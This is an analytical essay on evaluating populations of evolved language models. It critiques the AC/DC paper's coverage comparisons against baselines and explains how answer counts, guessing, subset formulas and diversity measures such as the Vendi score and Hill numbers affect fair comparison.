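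Noise can also distort the one-sided difference. Two runs of the model with 60 coin-flip tasks differ on about 30 of them, so each run passes about 15 tasks that the other fails. At equal weights, a copy of a model would appear to add 6 percentage points to the original. A selection rule could choose the copy because of this chance difference, but retesting both models on just those 15 tasks would reveal the error, since each would pass about half of them.

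## Comparing populations of different sizes

Averaged over four model families, eight AC/DC models together cover 2.99 percentage points more of the benchmark tasks than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When a selection procedure picks one of the eight answers, AC/DC trails GPT-4o by 7.17 points. The main difference is that the first comparison allows AC/DC eight answers per task and GPT-4o only one. Adding models to a population cannot lower its coverage, so the larger population has an advantage unrelated to how varied its models are.

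### Eight answers against one

Dai and colleagues compared AC/DC with four kinds of baseline. The resampled assistant is a general-purpose model of the same size as AC/DC's models, and it answers each task 3 or 8 times at a temperature of 0.7. The experts are the three seed models, which answer once each. The large model comes from the same family but has 67 to 235 billion parameters. The large model and GPT-4o also answer once each. The table gives AC/DC's average lead in percentage points.

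| Baseline | Baseline's answers per task | Coverage, N=3 | Coverage, N=8 | One chosen answer, N=3 | One chosen answer, N=8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled assistant | 3 or 8 | +2.45 | +2.04 | +0.99 | +1.05 |
| Three experts | 3 | +3.99 | – | +1.34 | – |
| Large model | 1 | +2.68 | +10.19 | −3.89 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | −4.52 | +2.99 | −10.82 | −7.17 |

With three models, AC/DC covers less than GPT-4o solves, and with eight it covers more, while GPT-4o's score stays the same. The resampled assistant's eight answers cover 8.2 points more than the large model solves and 1.0 point more than GPT-4o solves. Extra answers alone, without any evolution, would therefore have produced about four-fifths of AC/DC's 10.2-point lead over the large model. Dai and colleagues did not ask the large models or GPT-4o for eight answers, which would have made the comparison equal.

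The scores for one chosen answer are closer to what a user would experience. On multiple-choice tests, a language model compares the candidate answers in pairs until one remains. On mathematics, it chooses from all of them at once. On programming, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) picks the answer.

The drop from Coverage to these scores reflects more than the effect of choosing one answer, because the Coverage tests remove the answer options from four of the eight benchmarks, while the single-answer tests keep them. The other four benchmarks, two in mathematics and two in programming, are the same in both. On those four, AC/DC's eight Qwen2 models cover 83.4% of tasks on average, but the chosen answer is right on only 72.2%. The large Qwen2 model, with one answer, solves 77.6%. The eight models therefore produce right answers to more tasks than the large model, but the selection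 procedure misses too many of them to match its score.

The paper's table of these scores gives GPT-4o an average of 68.10%, but the whole row is copied from GPT-4o's row in the Coverage table. The leads that Dai and colleagues report imply that GPT-4o's average is 73.43%, whichever model family is used to calculate it. Using the printed 68.10% would shrink AC/DC's deficit at N=8 from 7.17 points to 1.84.

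### Asking a few models repeatedly

The resampled assistant is a better baseline for eight models because it also gives eight answers. A task counts as solved under Coverage if at least one answer is right, so if the assistant solves a task 30% of the time, eight independent answers raise the probability to $1-0.7^8$, or 94%.

Dai and colleagues also tried eight answers from the three experts, with three each from the general assistant and the coding model and two from the mathematics model. The table shows Coverage of all eight benchmarks.

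| Family | One assistant, eight answers | Three experts, eight answers | Eight AC/DC models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 71.19% | 72.86% | 70.15% |
| Qwen2.5 | 74.43% | 75.48% | 75.04% |
| Qwen3 | 77.26% | 79.57% | 78.80% |
| DeepSeek | 53.33% | 53.63% | 60.37% |

In the Qwen2 comparison, one model with 7 billion parameters beats eight evolved models with 56 billion in total. This result depends on the limit on answer length. When Dai and colleagues lowered the limit for mathematics and programming answers, the evolved AC/DC models led by 67.09% to 66.71%.

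The paper's text is more favourable to AC/DC than its tables are. One appendix says AC/DC is consistently better than the resampled assistant in every family, which is wrong for Qwen2. Another says AC/DC gains more from extra answers than resampling does. That is true for Qwen2.5 (the family in the accompanying chart) and Qwen3, but not for Qwen2 or DeepSeek. On average, going from three answers to eight adds 7.9 points for the resampled assistant and 7.5 for AC/DC.

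The assistant is also one of the seed models, so AC/DC could beat it by producing better individual models rather than more varied ones. Sampling the best evolved model eight times would test this. If that model covered as much as the full task force, the variety among the models would not be increasing coverage.

The three experts beat AC/DC in every family except DeepSeek, where AC/DC's lead is large enough to put it 0.7 points ahead overall. AC/DC's loss on Qwen3 is less robust than its other two losses because it depends on one benchmark, MBPP. Without MBPP, AC/DC would lead on Qwen3 by 77.8% to 77.3%. The Qwen3 experts' MBPP score rose 13.8 points, from 81.6% with three answers to 95.4% with eight, compared with gains of 5.6 to 8.4 points in the other families.

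Dai and colleagues reply that the 3-3-2 split is hand-tuned and that other splits would give different results. They also object that the baseline draws repeatedly on a limited set of models and does not separate the benefit of more calls from the discovery of new models. They add that AC/DC still wins on all four benchmarks without options in every family except Qwen2.

The objection to the split is reasonable, although another appendix calls the same split arbitrary and suggests that it makes the baseline stronger. Trying several splits would resolve this without creating any new models. The objection about extra calls is weaker, since both sides make eight calls. It is stronger for the comparisons with GPT-4o and the large models, where only AC/DC gets more than one call. A better argument for evolution is that a run leaves about 80 models to choose from, while good public experts from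 one base model are scarce. Resampling three experts might stop helping sooner than adding new models does, but a comparison at eight answers can't show that.

### Models, answers, tasks and pools

"N=8" can mean eight models or eight answers from one model. The groups above also came from very different pools of candidates.

| Group | Different models | Answers per task | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
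| AC/DC | 8 | 8 | About 80 evolved models |
| Resampled assistant | 1 | 8 | None |
| Three experts | 3 | 8 | Public models, picked by hand |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | None |

The number of different models determines how much memory a group needs. Dai and colleagues emphasise that AC/DC can match a large model with fewer parameters in total. They say that three 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models have 17% of the parameters of the 67-billion-parameter one, but the correct figure is 31% (21/67). Resampling one small model requires even fewer parameters.

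Coverage increases with the number of answers, which also determines most of the computation needed at inference. A group of three models can give three answers or thirty, so a report that gives only the number of models omits the number of answers, which is more important.

Coverage is a share, so the number of tasks has no such built-in effect on it, but it does determine how precise the share is. The number of tasks in a benchmark also determines how much each task counts in an average that weights benchmarks equally. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each problem moves the eight-benchmark average by 0.08 points, far more than an MMLU question does.

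A larger pool offers more groups to choose from. A pool of 16 models contains 12,870 possible groups of eight, and a pool of 80 contains about 29 billion. The best group from the larger pool will usually cover more tasks, even if the models in both pools are equally varied. Part of its lead will be luck if the same tasks are used both to pick the group and to score it. AC/DC avoids this luck by picking on synthetic tasks and scoring on benchmarks, but it keeps the legitimate benefit of a large pool.

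### Guessing

On a multiple-choice test, extra answers raise Coverage even when the models know nothing. If a question has $m$ options, at least one of $N$ random guesses is right with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^N$$

If models guess independently at random on a question with four options, the chance that at least one is correct is 25% for one model, 58% for three and 90% for eight. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 85% on average in one attempt, so eight models that only guess would together score higher. Four models that always chose different options would reach 100%.

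This is why AC/DC's Coverage tests have no answer options. Dai and colleagues also limited answers to 256 tokens, partly to make models recall an answer instead of reasoning towards a guess. The published GPQA scores fit a test of 448 questions with options and 298 without, so the rewriting apparently dropped a third of the questions because they made no sense without their options.

The length limit seems to have hurt the large models badly. Qwen2.5-72B solved none of the 298 GPQA questions, while three answers from the 7-billion-parameter assistant covered 8%. Even with answer options and a longer length limit, the large model scored 10.7% on GPQA, less than half of what random guessing would give. A lack of knowledge can't explain a score below chance, so many of its answers were probably too long or in the wrong format. AC/DC's lead over the large models therefore reflects its shorter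 answers as well as the wider range of questions it can solve.

Removing the options doesn't stop all guessing, because some BBH problems have yes-or-no answers, which a model can guess without seeing a list. The judge's mistakes also accumulate, as lucky guesses do. If the judge accepts 2% of wrong answers, there is a 15% chance that it will accept at least one of eight independent wrong answers and count the problem as solved.

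### The Coverage of a random subset

Suppose one population has eight models and another has three. A fair comparison would be between the smaller population's coverage and the average coverage of three models drawn at random from the larger one. This average can be calculated exactly by counting, without drawing any samples.

If $c$ of the $N$ models solve a task, then $N-c$ fail it. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ ways to draw $n$ models, and $\binom{N-c}{n}$ of these contain only models that fail. The probability that the draw includes at least one model that solves the task is therefore

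$$1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If fewer than $n$ models fail the task, the second term is zero and every draw covers it. Averaging the probability over all tasks gives the expected Coverage at size $n$. For eight models:

| Models that solve the task | n=1 | n=3 | n=5 | n=8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.250 | 0.643 | 0.893 | 1 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.500 | 0.929 | 1 | 1 |

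At $n=1$ the probability is $c/N$, so the average over tasks is the models' mean accuracy. At $n=N$ the average is the ordinary Coverage. The curve between these points shows how much of a population's Coverage depends on tasks that only one or two models solve.

Suppose eight models attempt 100 tasks. All eight solve 30 of them, four models solve each of another 20, two solve each of another 20, one solves each of another 20, and none solves the last 10. Their Coverage is 90%, but three random members would cover only 69% on average. A population of three models with a Coverage of 72% is therefore slightly broader at equal size, although its Coverage is 18 points lower than that of all eight.

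The same formula gives pass@k, a common measure in tests of code generation. For pass@k, $N$ is the number of answers from one model, $c$ is the number that are right, and the result is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers would be right. Ecologists use the formula for rarefaction, to compare a region where they surveyed many plots with one where they surveyed few. It gives the number of species they would expect to find in fewer plots. A model corresponds to a plot, and a task it solves corresponds to a species found there.

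Rarefaction assumes that the members of the population are interchangeable draws from some source. Repeated answers from one model fit this assumption well, but a group picked for its joint Coverage does not, because each member is included to solve tasks that the others miss. In the twelve-task example, two models picked at random from A, B and C cover 75% of the tasks on average, while picking the best pair would give A and B, or B and C, which cover 83%.

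AC/DC, for example, picks its best three models and its best eight separately from an archive of about 80. Three random members of the eight would normally cover less than the three it would have picked, so the formula would underestimate AC/DC's coverage at N=3. To compare picked groups, an evaluator should use the same picking rule to choose the same number of models from pools of equal size. The formula is still suitable for comparing whole archives by how much a random handful of their models would cover.

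It can also only estimate what a smaller population would solve. We cannot tell from three models' results how many new tasks a fourth would solve, so we have to compare the populations at the size of the smaller one.

### What duplicates do to each measure

Adding duplicates doesn't change coverage, but it usually changes measures based on distance or similarity. Suppose that no two of the models X, Y and Z solve any of the same tasks, so the cosine distance between any two is 1. The table shows what happens when copies or Z are added to a population of X and Y.

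| Population | Coverage | Mean pairwise distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | Starting value | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X, X, X, Y | Unchanged | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| X, X, Y, Y | Unchanged | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| X, Y, Z | Higher | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Mean pairwise distance is the average distance over all pairs of different members. If a population has one X and one Y, at distance 1, adding two copies of X gives six pairs. Three are X with Y and three are X with X, at distance 0, so the mean falls from 1 to 0.5. The sum of the distances rises from 1 to 3, so using the sum would lead to the opposite conclusion, that diversity had increased.

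The Vendi score starts from the table of similarities between every two models, with 1 for identical ones. Dividing the entries by $N$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines the measure as the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

For X, X, X and Y, the non-zero eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, which gives a Vendi score of 1.75. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) interprets a score of $v$ to mean that the population is as diverse as $v$ completely dissimilar members. The score lies between 1 and $N$, so three models can score at most 3, however different they are, while eight can reach 8.

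The measures can give conflicting results even when no model is an exact copy of another. The next table shows the effect of adding C, a model similar to A, to the population of A and B in the twelve-task example.

| Population | Coverage | Mean pairwise distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 83% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| A, B, C | 83% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.17 |

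C solves no new tasks, so adding it doesn't change how many tasks the population solves. It lowers the average distance because it is close to A, but raises the Vendi score because it isn't identical to A. Depending on the measure, adding C makes the population more diverse, less diverse or no different.

Ecology's Hill numbers are an older way to count effective members. They require the evaluator to sort the population into kinds first. If $p_i$ is the share of members of kind $i$, the Hill number of order $q$ is

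$$\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Order 0 is the number of kinds, and order 1 (the limit as $q$ approaches 1) is the exponential of the entropy. Higher orders give less weight to rare kinds. For X, X, X and Y, orders 0, 1 and 2 give 2, 1.75 and 1.6. The lowest orders are the most relevant to a team that needs its one specialist in Y, because the specialist's tasks count fully towards Coverage however many copies of X there are.

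*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that Hill numbers require the prevalence of each kind and ignore similarity between kinds. It extends the Vendi score to the same range of orders. Both limitations of Hill numbers matter for skill vectors. With 250 tasks, almost every model has its own vector. If every distinct vector counted as a kind, 16 near-copies would get a Hill number close to 16.

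How an evaluator groups the members also affects the result. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) measured the variety of 73 website designs and got an order-2 Vendi score of 12.0. When it sorted the sites into six types and counted each site that fitted none of them as its own type, the order-2 Hill number was 6.0.

Mean pairwise distance is the expected distance between two members drawn at random, so a random subset has the same value on average as the whole population. Populations of different sizes therefore need no correction if they are random samples from their sources. However, the measure describes only pairs. In the first table, X, Y and Z together score no higher than X and Y alone.

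Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, deliberately chose this behaviour for teams of simulated robots that learn together. Their measure, SND, is the mean pairwise distance between the robots' policies, the rules by which they choose actions. To find the distance between two policies, it gives them the same observations and compares the actions they would probably take. If $n$ robots fall into $n_c$ equal groups of identical members, at distance $x$ from one another, then

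$$\text{SND}=x\,\frac{n(n_c-1)}{n_c(n-1)}$$

When every robot is its own group, this equals $x$ for any $n$. With two groups, it equals $x$ for two robots and falls towards $x/2$ as the number of copies grows.

Bettini and colleagues tested both cases on robots that had to reach goals. They compared SND with an older measure, Hierarchic Social Entropy, which groups robots into clusters at every possible distance threshold and adds up the entropy of the clusters. When each robot had its own goal, SND stayed between about 1.4 and 1.5 as the team grew from two to eight robots, while Hierarchic Social Entropy rose from 1.51 to 5.21. When half of each team shared one goal and the other half shared another, SND fell from 1.49 to 0.81 over the same sizes. Hierarchic Social Entropy rose slightly, from 1.49 to 1.91, because robots with the same goal did not learn identical policies. It would have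 stayed constant if the copies had been exact. They present the two measures as complementary. For a set of models that has to cover many tasks, SND would not reflect the main benefit of adding a third or fourth specialist.

Nearest-neighbour distance is useful for spotting copies, but it shrinks as a population grows. When more members are drawn at random from the same source, each is likely to have a closer neighbour, even though the source is no less varied.

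Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison of such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They tested 21 measures on collections of sentences and simulated data points, varying one of three properties: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how different the categories were. They checked whether each measure put the collections in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did fairly well on simulated data, but its correlation with the right order was about half as high on real text, and they advise against using it. Graph entropy did best on text, with an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.82 for mean nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score.

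This is a reason not to rely on mean pairwise distance alone, but the study doesn't show which measure to use across different sizes, because every collection had 10,000 items. At a fixed size, the sum and the mean of the same distances always produce the same ranking, so the tests could not distinguish them. Su and colleagues also used sentence embeddings, not lists of passes and fails, so the ranking of measures might change for skill vectors.

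### When the populations took different tests

Matching the number of models and answers does not make two populations comparable if each has its own tasks. A raw count of differences depends on the number of tasks. Dividing by that number corrects for this, so 30 differing tasks out of 250 and 120 out of 1,000 both become 12%. The shares still depend on which tasks each set contains, because one set may be easier or have more near-copies of the same question.

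AC/DC's synthetic tasks are particularly unsuitable for comparing runs. Each run generates its own tasks and drops any that no model in its population can solve, so Coverage of the remaining tasks is close to 100% whether the population is strong or weak. A set of tasks from outside both runs avoids this problem. If none is available, an evaluator could test both populations on both runs' tasks and report all four results, to show whether each population does better on its own run's tasks.

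*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) measures diversity using vectors whose length depends on the population size. A language model writes reward functions, which are programs that score a simulated agent's behaviour, and each reward function trains one policy. The system then scores every policy on every reward function, so in a population of $N$ policies, each policy has a profile, a vector of $N$ scores. For each reward function, the system rescales the scores so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. Behavioural diversity is the mean pairwise cosine distance between the rescaled profiles.

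This makes the distance between two policies depend on which others are present. Suppose policy 1 scores 10 and 4 on two reward functions, and policy 2 scores 6 and 8. Rescaling turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the distance is 1. Any two policies would get the same result if each scored higher than the other on its own reward function, however small the margin. If a third policy is added with its own reward function, and it scores 0 on the first two reward functions while the first two policies tie for the lowest score on the third, the profiles of the first two become (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 1, 0). The distance between them falls to 0.16, although neither policy has changed.

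Habitats ended with 1.8 times the diversity of a version without population-level planning, averaged over four environments. Both versions started with the same number of policies, but their populations could then grow to different sizes, and each version used its own reward functions. The ratio therefore reflects differences in the test as well as differences in behaviour.

A later experiment by Bolouri and colleagues is a sounder comparison because it controls for the number of policies, how they were picked and the tasks. They drew 15 surviving policies at random from each method's final population and tested all the sets on ten tasks chosen before evolution began. A controller learned to switch among the 15 policies in a set. After 10,000 training episodes, the controllers with policies from Habitats won more often than those with policies from the other methods.

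AC/DC's difficulty weights cause a similar problem. They depend on how many models in the current population fail each task, so the weighted difference between two models changes with the rest of the population. In the twelve-task example, B's one-sided difference from F was 57.1 with A also present, but would be 44.4 if the population were only B and F (leaving out the unsolved task B6 in both cases). The weights suit selection within one population, where solving a task that few other models solve should count for more. For comparisons between populations, every task should have the same weight, or the weights should come from one fixed reference group.

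### A reporting procedure

The following steps would allow readers to compare populations of different sizes:

1. Choose a common set of tasks that no search used. Fix the prompts, length limits and scoring in advance, and avoid multiple-choice questions if the results will include Coverage.
2. For each population, state the number of different models, the answers per task, the number of tasks, the size of the pool and the rule that picked the models.
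3. Publish every result for every model and task. The pass counts $c$ are enough to calculate the Coverage curve, but distances require the full table.
4. Compare Coverage at equal numbers of answers. For whole populations, use the subset formula down to the smaller size. For picked groups, repeat the picking at each size from equally large pools, with separate tasks for picking and scoring.
5. Include a baseline in which the best single model from the population gives the same number of answers. The difference between its Coverage and the population's is the benefit of using different models.
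6. Report the accuracy of one chosen answer on the same version of the tests, together with the selection method. Readers can then see how much of the Coverage is usable.
7. Report mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score separately from Coverage, with equal task weights. Calculate the Vendi score on random subsets of equal size, drawn without replacement. Drawing eight models with replacement yields only 5.3 different ones on average, and *One Tool, One Taste?* rejects that method because the duplicates bias diversity scores downwards.
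8. Repeat the whole search several times and show the spread between runs. Subsets of one population show how much the result depends on which of its models are included, but not whether a new search would produce an equally broad population.
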